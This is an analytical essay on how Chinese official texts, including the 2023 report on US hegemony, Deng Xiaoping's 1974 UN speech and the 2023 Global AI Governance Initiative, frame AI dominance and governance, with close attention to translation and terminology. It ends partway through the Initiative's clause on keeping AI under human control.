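# Chinese official framings of AI hegemony as the outcome to prevent

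## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the key words mean

Since 2021 the Chinese government has set out its views on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in speeches, plans, diplomatic papers and answers to journalists. In much of this material, it argues that no single country or closed group of countries should dominate AI and use that position to hold others back. The Chinese word for this kind of domination is 霸权 (*baquan*), or "hegemony", and Chinese officials most often accuse the United States of it. In their main texts on AI, however, they seldom use the word and prefer milder phrases for the same complaint. In several of these texts, they also warn that people could lose control of AI systems.

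Three questions make such varied texts comparable: which outcome the author wants the world to prevent, who would cause it, and what remedy the author proposes. The answers vary with the speaker and the audience, and they depend on a few political words that are hard to translate precisely into English.

### How official texts rank

In China the Communist Party decides policy and the government carries it out, so a text's authority depends on which body backs it. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Howard Wang (2025) finds that the party gives the most weight to documents its leaders have approved together, such as the five-year plans and the reports to the Party Congress, which meets every five years. For these documents, leaders appoint and instruct a team to research and write the text,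 other officials comment, and the Politburo, a body of some two dozen top leaders, usually gives final approval. A congress report, whose first readers are the officials who must carry it out, takes about a year and attracts several thousand proposed revisions.

Speeches by Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and the country's president, also rank near the top. They can come out of the same drafting process, and party rules require officials to check their own regulations against them. The audience for a speech matters as much as its rank. At Politburo study sessions, leaders hear a lecture and Xi speaks, and the Washington think tank CSIS considers these sessions important signals of what the leadership cares about. A keynote at an international conference also carries Xi's authority, but it is meant to persuade foreigners.

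The State Council (China's cabinet) and its ministries issue plans for AI and other fields that set out what officials and companies should build, fund or regulate. The State Council Information Office publishes China's white papers. According to the Hoover Institution's *Chinese Influence Operations Bureaucracy*, that office is also the party's External Propaganda Leading Group under another name. The first white paper, in 1991, was about human rights, and the South China Morning Post's *White papers* says they often address controversial topics for an international audience. White papers are therefore good evidence of the case Beijing wants to make abroad, but weaker evidence of what it plans to do.

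Position papers come from the foreign ministry. The *Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) 2022 Budget* (2022) lists the ministry's duties, the first of which is to implement the party's foreign policy directives. The ministry also negotiates on arms control, represents China at the United Nations and translates diplomatic documents. Its Policy Planning Department writes speeches and major policy documents, according to the profile *Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China*. Position papers are read mainly by other governments, often in the middle of a negotiation.

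The ministry's spokespersons rank lower. They answer journalists' questions at regular briefings, often within hours of an American announcement, and their answers show the government's position that day. A foreign minister's remarks normally carry more weight than theirs but less than a party leader's. Wang Yi, the current minister, is an exception because he also sits on the Politburo and runs the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. A column in The Diplomat, *When Wang Yi Speaks, It's Not Just China's Foreign Minister Talking* (2026), notes that he is the first person in modern Chinese history to hold all three posts at once, and argues that foreign governments can no longer dismiss his words as a messenger's.

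Outsiders most often go wrong when interpreting state media commentary. Editorials in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, convey the view of the Central Committee, and its "commentator" articles rank just below them in authority. Specialists disagree about the authority of the paper's foreign affairs column, published under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China". Howard Wang treats it as authoritative. The political scientist Michael Swaine first called it "quasi-authoritative" and later downgraded it to a prominent kind of non-authoritative comment, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). *Global Times*, a mass-market paper under *People's Daily*, has even less authority. In 2016 The Guardian based a headline about Chinese plans to seize Taiwan by force on a *Global Times* editorial. It correctly attributed the view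 to "state media", but this told readers very little about government policy.

Officials at these levels do not always agree. An analysis in China Focus compared foreign policy statements by the general secretary, the premier, the Information Office and the foreign minister, and found the widest gaps between the premier and the rest. So a sharp phrase from a spokesperson doesn't reliably show what Xi would endorse.

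### Set phrases, and why counting words misleads

Party leaders announce policy in fixed formulas, or *tifa* (提法), and officials show loyalty by repeating them word for word. One that matters for AI is the charge that a state is "overstretching" national security (泛化国家安全概念), meaning that it labels ordinary trade or technology a security matter in order to restrict it. Xi used it in his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

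Wang argues that the importance of a formula depends on how it arose, where it stands in the party's major documents and how widely other officials take it up, not on how often it appears. After the Party Congress of 2022, foreign analysts noted that "security" occurred 91 times in the report, against 54 times in the previous one, and some concluded that it had overtaken other priorities, which Wang considers a mistake. The rarity of "hegemony" in Chinese AI texts is therefore not enough to establish how much the leadership worries about it, though it does suggest that the drafters of high-ranking texts for a world audience preferred other words.

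### Why hegemony is not simply leadership

In English, "hegemony" can be neutral or even positive. Astrid Nordin (2014), in *Hegemony in Chinese?*, traces it to a Latin term for predominance or leadership, and cites theorists who argued that the United States could be a "benevolent despot" supplying the world with public goods. Scholars still disagree about whether the word implies that followers consent, as an article in China-US Focus explains.

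The Chinese word is much harder to use approvingly. Its root, 霸 (*ba*), also appears in words for forcible takeover, aggressiveness and despotic conduct. Nordin concludes that it denotes leadership through force and coercion, and that it carries a moral judgement. The scholar Yan Xuetong contrasts it with 王 (*wang*), which his translators render as "humane authority", the rule of a power that others follow because they admire it. In this usage, a state may be immensely strong without being a hegemon. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, the party's definition depends on the type of power a state uses, not on how much it has.

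Chinese institutions can therefore praise leadership and condemn hegemony without contradiction. *Jointly Building a New Model of Global Leadership* (2025), a report by a think tank of the state news agency Xinhua, presents the world as suffering from a "leadership deficit". Opposition to hegemony is much older. Mao Zedong accused both the United States and the Soviet Union of hegemony, and Deng Xiaoping made opposing it one of the party's main tasks for the 1980s. A 2005 government white paper stated that China "did not seek hegemony in the past, nor does it now", and would not seek it when stronger.

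That pledge is narrower than it sounds in English. It rules out bullying but leaves China free to seek a lead in AI or any other technology. Nordin's objection goes further. She finds that Chinese theorists who contrast a good Chinese order with a bad American one keep the hierarchy and change only who is at the top. She mainly criticizes academic writing, but the problem also applies to official usage, because a leading power is rarely a neutral judge of whether it coerces anyone.

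Officials also speak of technological hegemony, by which they mean using a lead in technology to hold other states back or make them dependent.

### Monopoly, sovereignty and the right to develop

Monopoly (垄断, *longduan*) is the everyday commercial term used in the title of China's Anti-Monopoly Law. In diplomacy it refers to exclusive control of a technology or its supply. Unlike hegemony, which is a charge about how states behave, monopoly can describe a company's position. The two terms often appear together in Chinese complaints because control of something scarce, such as advanced chips, gives a government the means to coerce others.

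Sovereignty (主权) has a stricter meaning in Chinese official usage than in much Western debate. *Sovereignty*, Jerker Hellström's entry in the Decoding China Project's dictionary of Chinese political terms, describes the official concept as absolute and indivisible. It covers a government's exclusive control over political, economic, cultural and technological activity within its borders, and it excludes outside scrutiny of matters such as human rights. Beijing has already extended the concept to the internet, using "cyber sovereignty" to justify state control over what users can read. AI sovereignty is likewise a state's claim to decide how AI is built, supplied and used on its territory, free of outside interference. The right belongs to the state and does not help citizens who object to their own government's use of AI.

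Development (发展) in Chinese official usage means, above all, modernisation through technology. Marina Rudyak, in the Decoding China Project's *Development*, contrasts this with the approach of Western donors, who often attach conditions about democracy or corruption to their aid. Beijing rejects such conditions and holds that each state should choose its own path. It also treats development as a right. In its 2016 white paper *The Right to Development*, the government called development "an inalienable human right", and a 2025 article in China Daily, a state newspaper, linked that right to fairer opportunities for countries that developed late. Applied to AI, this becomes the claim of equal development rights, which holds that every state, whatever its size, strength or social system, may develop and use the technology. To a government that accepts this claim, export controls, the rules by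 which a state licenses or forbids sales of listed technology abroad, look less like commercial policy and more like the denial of a right.

### What translation adds and removes

One headline about Xi's July 2026 speech was stronger than the speech itself. The Next Web, a technology news site, titled its report *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026), but the Chinese text contains neither 垄断 (monopoly) nor 霸权 (hegemony). In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) said that AI should be a symphony that countries play together, not one country's "solo performance" (独奏, a musical solo). Ana-Maria Stanciuc's article quoted the line accurately and reasonably took Washington to be its implied target, though Xi never named the United States as the offender. The headline turned that hint into an accusation, because monopolising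 AI means shutting competitors out, which "solo performance" does not necessarily imply.

Official translators can soften a text too. In the same speech, Xi listed China's initiatives on AI and ended by saying China steadily contributes 中国方案, "Chinese solutions". The official English omits the phrase and has China "contributing steadily to the global AI governance". The phrase matters because Xi has called since 2013 for the promotion of Chinese values and solutions abroad (Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding China Dictionary*).

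安全 (*anquan*) is harder to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and systems that escape control, and "security" for protection against attackers or hostile states. Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English translation uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which the newsletter Sinocism edited from a translation by the AI model Claude, uses "safety". Either is defensible, but English readers would connect the sentence to a different debate depending on the word used.

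### What "catastrophic outcome" means in AI debates

Researchers and officials who speak of catastrophic outcomes from AI usually mean one of three things. The first is misuse that causes mass harm, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because it acts on aims its makers never intended. The third is power concentration, where one state, company or small group gains decisive power through AI and might then be impossible to dislodge. Hegemony in the Chinese sense only partly overlaps with power concentration. It concerns relations between states, so it leaves out a company that becomes too powerful to regulate or a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove at home. It also covers much that few people would call a catastrophe,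 such as a poor country's lasting dependence on foreign chips.

### What official texts can and cannot prove

An official text shows what view a body publicly stated, how senior that body is, when it made the statement, and to whom. Such statements matter in China because the leadership's set phrases also serve as instructions to the bureaucracy. They do not show what Xi or his colleagues privately believe, or whether they fear American dominance of AI more than losing control of the technology.

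Party leaders argue in internal channels (内部, *neibu*) and publish the result in open ones (公开, *gongkai*). Wang observes that in the open channels they try to project foresight and continuity. Disagreements can stay out of the public record for years. In 1978 Deng broke with Mao's view that the world was in an age of war and revolution, and the party declared peace and development the theme of the times. Leaders kept disputing this, and "peace and development" did not enter a Party Congress report until 1987.

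Xi's choice of words also depends on his audience. According to The Asan Forum's *China and the "Definition Gap"*, when abroad he avoids expressions such as "Western hostile forces" that the party still uses internally. Bandurski and colleagues describe anti-hegemonic language as part of a deliberate effort to build "discourse power", the ability to set the terms in which other countries discuss world affairs. They also think this language has gained ground because it addresses real grievances about inequality and Western hypocrisy. Beijing may still mean what it says when a phrase is useful to it. Comparing what Xi tells different audiences is a partial check on sincerity. A warning he gives to both the Politburo and foreign guests is better evidence of conviction than one he gives only to foreigners, and the evidence is stronger still if the government spends money or accepts limits on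 its own conduct because of it.

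## The 2023 foreign ministry report on American hegemony

In February 2023 China's foreign ministry released a report titled *US Hegemony and Its Perils*. In its technology chapter, as published by China Daily, Beijing argues that a country with a technical lead holds others back. The chapter mentions AI only once, but its complaint is close to the one Chinese diplomats later made about AI. The complaint applies a doctrine that Deng Xiaoping presented to the United Nations in 1974.

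### Authorship and timing

Foreign readers generally know the text as a foreign ministry report. Consortium News (2023), an American website, reprinted it as the ministry's statement, and a column in the South China Morning Post also named the ministry as the publisher. But the ministry credited the state news agency, Xinhua. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 21, 2023* (2023) records that the spokesman told reporters Xinhua had released the report the day before, and then summarised all five chapters. The ministry adopted the report's charges, whoever drafted it. The report is therefore good evidence of the government's public position, though it lacks the standing of a text that party leaders have approved together.

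The report appeared during a quarrel over a Chinese balloon that American fighter jets had shot down earlier that month. In his *Opening Statement* to a House committee, Daniel Kritenbrink (2023), the State Department's senior official for East Asia, called it a surveillance balloon that had violated US sovereignty and international law. Wang Wenbin called it an airship and described the decision to shoot it down as "yet another example of US hegemony".

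Wang was answering a question about Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, who had accused China of wanting to write its own rules for the world. Sherman (2023), in *Written Testimony for Deputy Secretary Sherman*, had told senators that China was the only competitor with "the intent and the means to reshape the international order". Wang turned the accusation back on the United States, citing the report as proof that it was the country breaking the rules. The ministry had used the same approach in *Reality Check* (2022), a rebuttal of a speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, and used it again in *America's Coercive Diplomacy and Its Harm* (2023) that May. Officials wrote these texts to win an argument with Washington, so they had little reason to include evidence for the US position.

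### Five kinds of hegemony

Each of the five chapters covers one kind of hegemony, and each heading adds a charge.

| Kind | Charge in the heading | Examples in Wang Wenbin's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Political | "Throwing Its Weight Around" | "Color revolutions" abroad; the Five Eyes intelligence partnership; the Quad, which joins the US with Japan, India and Australia |
| Military | "Wanton Use of Force" | Wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria |
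| Economic | "Looting and Exploitation" | Control of international financial bodies; sanctions |
| Technological | "Monopoly and Suppression" | Control of intellectual property; eavesdropping |
| Cultural | "Spreading False Narratives" | Paid misinformation; silencing other countries' media |

The Chinese title of *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) is harsher than the English one. A bilingual copy gives it as 美国的霸权霸道霸凌及其危害, which adds "domineering" (霸道) and "bullying" (霸凌) to "hegemony" (霸权). All three words begin with 霸, and the two added words stress conduct. Yet the English text also accuses the United States of "abusing" its hegemony, as if hegemony were a position that a state could use well or badly. The report never settles whether hegemony means the conduct or the position. If the position itself is the offence, a country could be guilty merely of being ahead in technology, which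 China also wants to be.

### How a technical lead becomes hegemony

The foreign ministry opens the technology chapter by accusing the United States of seeking to "deter other countries' scientific, technological and economic development". It traces this to intellectual property rules, saying that in 1994 Washington pushed through TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on the subject, and so spread American-style rules that let US companies take excessive profits from poorer countries.

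The report argues that when a foreign industry does catch up, the US government intervenes. Its older example is Japan, whose chipmakers were strong competitors in the 1980s. It describes how Washington opened a trade investigation, imposed tariffs and forced Tokyo to sign a semiconductor agreement, and claims that Japanese firms' market share fell from 50 percent to 10 percent as a result.

The ministry's main recent example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. It accuses Washington of "over-stretching" national security to keep Huawei out of the American market, cut off its supply of chips and operating systems, and coerce other countries into banning it from their 5G mobile networks. It also says the United States has put more than 1,000 Chinese companies on sanctions lists and shortened visas for Chinese students in some technical fields.

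Allies matter in this account because a blockade fails if China can buy the same goods elsewhere. The ministry complains that Washington lobbied the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also objects to groupings such as the "clean network", through which American officials invited fellow democracies to exclude Chinese equipment. It sees the talk of democracy as an excuse for protecting a monopoly. It ends by criticizing American spying, including on allied leaders such as Angela Merkel.

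Monopoly and suppression therefore reinforce each other. Control of a scarce technology gives Washington profit and leverage. It uses the leverage to weaken competitors, which preserves its control. The victims are countries that cannot build their own industries.

AI appears only in a list of "biotechnology, artificial intelligence and other high-end technologies" on which the United States has imposed controls. The report does not discuss what AI systems can do, whether a lead in AI would bring more lasting power than a lead in telecoms, or the risk of losing control of AI. At the time, ChatGPT had been public for less than three months, and Washington had announced broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China only the previous October. The chapter documents a general grievance about technology that officials could later extend to AI, but it is poor evidence that Beijing already saw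 American AI as a special danger.

The report's remedy is also general. Its conclusion, which China Daily also carries, tells Washington to examine its conduct and "quit its hegemonic, domineering and bullying practices". The report says big countries should prefer partnership to alliances, but it proposes no treaty or institution to govern technology.

### How well the claims hold up

The report's claim that Washington "cut off" Huawei's chips is too strong. Fortune (2023) reported three weeks earlier that the company could still buy some less-advanced components. But the restrictions on advanced chips were real, and the ministry was already protesting at reports that Washington would tighten them. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning called such measures "blatant technological hegemony", so the February report partly collected phrases officials were using at briefings. American officials argued that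 Huawei was a security risk and might help China spy, which the company denied. The report dismisses this concern without examining it, although it is the main point in dispute.

The case of Japan has a different weakness. American pressure on its chipmakers is well documented, but South Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers also expanded in the decades when Japan's share fell, and the report leaves them out. The ministry also claims that American pressure almost completely drove Japanese semiconductor firms out of global competition, yet complains a few paragraphs later that Washington needed Japan's help to keep chips and equipment from China. Making equipment is a different business from making chips, but Japan had evidently kept an important place in the industry.

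*US Hegemony and Its Perils* also accuses the United States of persuading Canada to "unwarrantedly" detain Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, for nearly three years. The length is right, since Canada arrested her in December 2018 on an American extradition request and she went home in September 2021. American prosecutors had charged her with misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. She pleaded not guilty, but in the agreement that ended the case she accepted a statement of facts, including that she had given the bank untrue information. The prosecution therefore had a factual basis, though Beijing can still argue that it was political.

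The American reply was a short tweet from Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing, who called the report "crude propaganda and unworthy of a great power". When a *Global Times* reporter asked Wang Wenbin about the tweet, he insisted that the report contained only "plain facts" and said that coercive diplomacy was what was unworthy of a great power (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2023*, 2023). Burns did not dispute any particular claim, and the South China Morning Post's columnist retorted that the coups and invasions listed in the report were historical record. Much of the report describes real events, and it is weakest in explaining why Washington acted or what resulted.

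### The doctrine behind the report

In April 1974, Deng led China's delegation to a United Nations special session on raw materials and development. In his address, *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People's Republic of China*, Deng (1974) accused both the United States and the Soviet Union of seeking world hegemony, and called the Soviet Union "especially vicious". He placed the two superpowers in a First World, the developing countries, including China, in a Third, and the other developed countries in between. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he personally directed the drafting of the address.

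Much of the speech was about economics, and parts of it resemble China's later position on AI. Deng accused rich countries of using their monopoly position to sell their products at high prices and buy raw materials at low ones. He wanted all countries to manage the world economy together, and he asked that technology transferred to poor countries be practical, economical and easy to use.

Deng condemned superpowers for using supply as a weapon, but he thought weak countries could fairly do so together. Arab states had recently restricted oil exports to punish Israel's supporters, and he told the assembly, "They did well, and rightly too." The 2023 complaint about cutting off chips belongs to this tradition, in which the justice of an embargo depends heavily on who imposes it and who is targeted.

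Deng also said that China was not a superpower, "nor will she ever seek to be one". He argued in Marxist terms that a big socialist country would become a superpower if it restored capitalism, and that the Cultural Revolution was meant to prevent this. If capitalism were restored anyway and China began to bully and exploit others, he said, the people of the world should oppose it and help the Chinese people to overthrow it.

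Deng repeated the promise after the original reasoning for it no longer held. The party later condemned the Cultural Revolution, and Deng opened the economy to private business and foreign capital. Yet Deng (1984), in *We Must Safeguard World Peace and Ensure Domestic Development*, still promised that China would "never seek hegemony or bully others", even once it was prosperous and powerful, though this time he did not invite anyone to overthrow China if it broke its promise.

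The preamble of the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (1982) commits the country to opposing "imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism", and the National People's Congress' *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) keeps the same words. The preamble omits the other part of this doctrine, the pledge never to seek hegemony, which leaders have instead repeated in speeches and white papers. Wang Jisi (2008), in *Multipolarity Versus Hegemonism*, describes China's official line on foreign affairs as generally consistent but notes that specialists interpret it differently. Here the consistency is mostly in the wording, since China has changed both whom it accuses of hegemony and the grounds for its own promise.

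### Into the period of AI diplomacy

The day after the hegemony report came out, the ministry released *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which explains a security programme Xi proposed in 2022. It is written for governments that might join, and its tone is milder. It lists hegemonism among the practices that contradict the UN Charter and that countries must reject, but does not name the United States as the offender.

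The paper mentions AI much later, in the fifteenth of its 20 priorities for cooperation. The ministry calls on countries to "prevent and manage potential security risks" from AI and other new technologies, and proposes an international mechanism with broad participation. It does not connect this to the passage on hegemonism. It treats AI as a hazard for states to manage together and blames no state for it. In a commentary, the former American ambassador David Shinn (2023) found little in the paper that went beyond long-standing principles such as sovereignty and opposition to sanctions. One of the paper's stock phrases, "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", reappeared that October in the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

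Hegemony and AI appear closer together in *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in September 2023 on Xi's idea that all countries share a common future. It says that no country may "dominate global affairs, dictate the future of others, or monopolize development advantages". It also opposes "technological blockades" and criticises countries that retreat behind a "small yard, high fence", the American phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. The next paragraph calls for AI rules that guard "the red line of human security" and take account of every country's interests, especially those of developing countries. That paragraph contains both concerns of later Chinese AI diplomacy, unequal access and danger to people, but the white paper still does not describe AI itself as an instrument of hegemony.

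They also restate the pledge and defend it against the view that rising powers always seek to dominate. They argue that there is "no iron law" to that effect, and that assuming one is itself "hegemonic thinking". The first point is reasonable, but it shows only that a rising power can restrain itself, not that China will. The second dismisses the doubt without answering it. As positive evidence, they claim that China has no record of colonisation or aggression, even from the long periods when it was among the world's strongest countries. This is untrue. The Ming dynasty conquered Vietnam in 1407 and ruled it as a province for two decades. The People's Republic invaded Vietnam in 1979, when Deng was China's leading figure, though Beijing calls that war a counterattack in self-defence.

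Commentators have since applied the word "hegemony" to AI more freely than these papers did. In May 2025 CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, accused Washington of trying to "retain technological hegemony" as China advanced in AI and semiconductors. The scholar Cai Cuihong goes further in an article that the newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated under the title *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*. Cai defines digital hegemony as a few countries using their advantages in technology, platforms, data and rules to dominate the global order, and lists AI first among the technologies at stake.

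## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement of China's general principles for governing AI worldwide. It repeats several complaints from the foreign ministry's February 2023 report on American hegemony and applies them to AI, but it does not accuse any country by name or use the word "hegemony". Later Chinese proposals on AI reuse much of its wording.

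Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for governments in China's programme of building railways, ports and communications networks abroad. In his speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), he listed eight steps China would take. He covered the Initiative in one sentence under the fifth step, on science and technology, just after promising more joint laboratories. Elsewhere in the speech he opposed "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling", but did not connect them to AI.

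The foreign ministry issued a summary that day and the full text on 20 October. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) then asked the UN secretary-general to circulate the text to the General Assembly. The UN published it on 30 October as document A/78/565, under five agenda items ranging from technology for sustainable development to the ban on biological weapons. Any member state can request circulation, and no vote follows, so its status as a UN document does not mean other governments agreed with the contents.

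China announced the initiative two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, thought the timing helped China set the tone for the diplomacy that followed.

### The eleven clauses

After three introductory paragraphs the Initiative has eleven clauses, which the drafters did not number. In the order of the text, they are:

| Subject | Danger named | What China proposes |
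|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI | None | Use AI to raise well-being and help with climate change and biodiversity |
| Sovereignty | Manipulation of opinion, disinformation, interference in other states | Suppliers respect sovereignty and obey local law |
| AI for good | Misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Follow international law; show restraint in military AI, "especially major countries" |
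| Equality | Exclusive groups, monopolies, coercive measures | Equal rights, shared knowledge, open-source AI |
| Testing and control | AI outside human control | Tests graded by risk; systems that people can explain, monitor and trace |
| Privacy | Theft and illegal use of personal data | Laws on privacy and data security |
| Fairness | Bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Avoid bias from data collection to finished product |
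| Ethics | None | Guidelines, ethical review, accountability |
| Participation | None | Gradual rule-making by consensus, respecting national differences |
| Technology for governance | AI risks in general | Use AI to prevent AI risks |
| Developing countries | Gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it | Assistance, a greater voice, UN talks on an international institution |

Much of the initiative would have been familiar to American and European policymakers. Huang observes that its proposals for risk-based testing resemble American, British and European ones. The clauses on sovereignty and equality are more distinctively Chinese.

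### Sovereignty when supplying AI abroad

Under the sovereignty clause, those who provide AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", in the English text published by the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney. In the same clause, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

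The Chinese original from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, differs from the English in two places. It also requires suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of the other country's laws (接受他国法律管辖). And China objects to exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) to manipulate opinion or interfere, where the English has only "using AI technologies". The Chinese wording describes a country using its lead in AI against others, which is close to what Chinese officials elsewhere call technological hegemony. Read literally, it would not cover a disinformation campaign by a state with no lead in AI.

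Chinese diplomats had been moving towards this clause for a year. Huang traced it to a foreign ministry paper of November 2022 on AI ethics, which called for regulation suited to "national conditions". Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador, repeated the point to the Security Council in July 2023. The Initiative went further by making sovereignty a principle of its own. The Diplomat's *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference* (2023) links this principle to Beijing's older claim to "cyber sovereignty". Xi made the connection himself three weeks after announcing the Initiative. According to the foreign ministry's summary, *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023), he called for respect for cyber sovereignty and each country's way of governing the internet, and promised work on the Initiative.

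The main criticism is that the clause protects governments from foreigners but does not protect people from their own governments. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that China's proposals put state authority first and make no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information. She connects this to China's domestic rules, which since 2023 have required providers of generative AI to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion. Companies therefore filter what their models learn and what they answer, and these filters can remain when other countries adopt the models. One of her examples is a chatbot in Uganda adapted from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism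 of Uganda's government.

DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) makes the related charge that Chinese firms sell networks, data centres, applications and governance frameworks as a bundle, which makes each part harder to replace. It describes the result as a digital order that places government control above rights.

Chinese scholars answer that states differ and that no outsider should choose for them. Several of their essays appear with translations in lcbackerblog's *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024). Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, treats AI policy as each state's sovereign business but also wants countries to reach a common standard. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, denies that the Initiative neglects people. He traces its "people-centred" language to an old Chinese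 idea that the state should serve the people, and says it incorporates Western thinking about human rights but rejects the use of rights as a weapon. He says AI should respect individual rights but also aim at the common good. Zhang Dongdong's *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024) contrasts China's "mutual learning" between civilisations with a Western outlook that Zhang associates with a clash between them.

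The wording partly supports the reply. A small country has good reason to fear that a stronger one will use AI to influence its voters, and the clause does not limit its protection to authoritarian states. The duty to obey local law is also ordinary, since the European Union requires the same of foreign companies that sell AI there. The Initiative also addresses the interests of individuals elsewhere, in its clauses on privacy and discrimination.

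But the Initiative sets no limit on what a local law may demand. If a government orders a supplier to block criticism or hand over users' messages, the sovereignty clause supports the government. The privacy clause offers little protection, because it opposes "illegal" collection of personal information, and a state can make its own surveillance legal. The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the English text, and the Chinese text uses 权益 ("rights and interests") instead of 人权 ("human rights"). Human rights law could still apply through the clause on AI for good, under which states should respect "the relevant international laws". For China, those laws exclude much of the main treaty on free expression, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it has signed but never ratified.

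China had accepted stronger language before. According to Huang, in 2021 it joined a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance, and its 2022 ethics paper discussed human rights and basic freedoms. Unfamiliarity with such terms is therefore unlikely to explain the omission in 2023.

The Ugandan chatbot is a useful test of both sides' arguments. If Beijing had arranged for it to promote Chinese views, that would breach China's own rule against manipulating opinion abroad, though the rule concerns deliberate use and local developers adapted this model. Ugandans might also object to the chatbot's softened criticism of their government, but the rule protects states, and their government has little reason to complain. On this point the critics are right about the text, because non-interference explains why one government should leave another's population alone but not why that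 population should have no claim against its own rulers.

### Equal rights and the charge of exclusion

The equality clause first stated what became a fixed Chinese position, that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Size" and "strength" cover small and poor countries. "Social system" customarily refers to the difference between socialism and capitalism, and its inclusion rules out treating Communist Party government as a reason to deny China access to AI.

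Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, repeated the sentence at Bletchley Park two weeks later. In the official translation that Reuters quoted, he referred only to countries' "size and scale". He may have dropped "social system" to suit a largely Western audience, or the interpreter may have omitted it.

A right to develop AI could mean that nobody may obstruct a country, or that richer countries must help it. China is much firmer about obstruction. It "opposes" barriers outright but says only that "efforts should be made" to assist developing countries, without naming a donor or amount. Freedom from obstruction most helps countries that already have engineers, companies and money, as China does, because a country without them can build very little even if nobody obstructs it.

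The rest of the clause describes how states violate equality. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct others. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a UN term for sanctions that states impose without Security Council approval. The Diplomat read the passage as implicit criticism of American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi's speech.

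Lu Chuanying identifies the groups more specifically, including AUKUS (the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States), the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, an AI partnership between the US and India, and a working group on AI and human rights in the Freedom Online Coalition. All of these restrict their membership, but China's wording covers groups formed *to obstruct* other countries' AI, and Lu does not show that each has that aim. A working group on human rights seems an especially poor fit. China was also building smaller groups of its own. That August, Xi had proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa).

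The English translation again omits a qualification. In Chinese, China opposes *maliciously* (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI and *maliciously* cutting the supply chain. A government that restricts exports for a sincere security reason could say it is not acting maliciously. China could use that defence itself, since in August 2023 it had begun requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The United States could use it equally well. When Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the new chip restrictions, she warned of the harm AI could do "in the wrong hands and in the wrong militaries". The equality clause rejects the idea that a country is the "wrong hands" because of its social system, but it does not address the concern about its military.

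Gao Lin, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and online content, gave a broader defence to foreign journalists that November. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* quotes him asking, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" He had a point about bargaining, because a country has less reason to accept rules from others who are trying to hold it back. But countries can cooperate on safety without equal access to technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed limits on nuclear weapons during a Western embargo on advanced technology.

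China also calls in this clause for open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Huang's editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk found this awkward, because the Cyberspace Administration had recently blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

### AI "under human control"

In the clause on testing, China asks organisations that develop AI to make it easier to explain and predict, to ensure that it "always remains under human control", and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also asks governments to promote testing based on risk levels.

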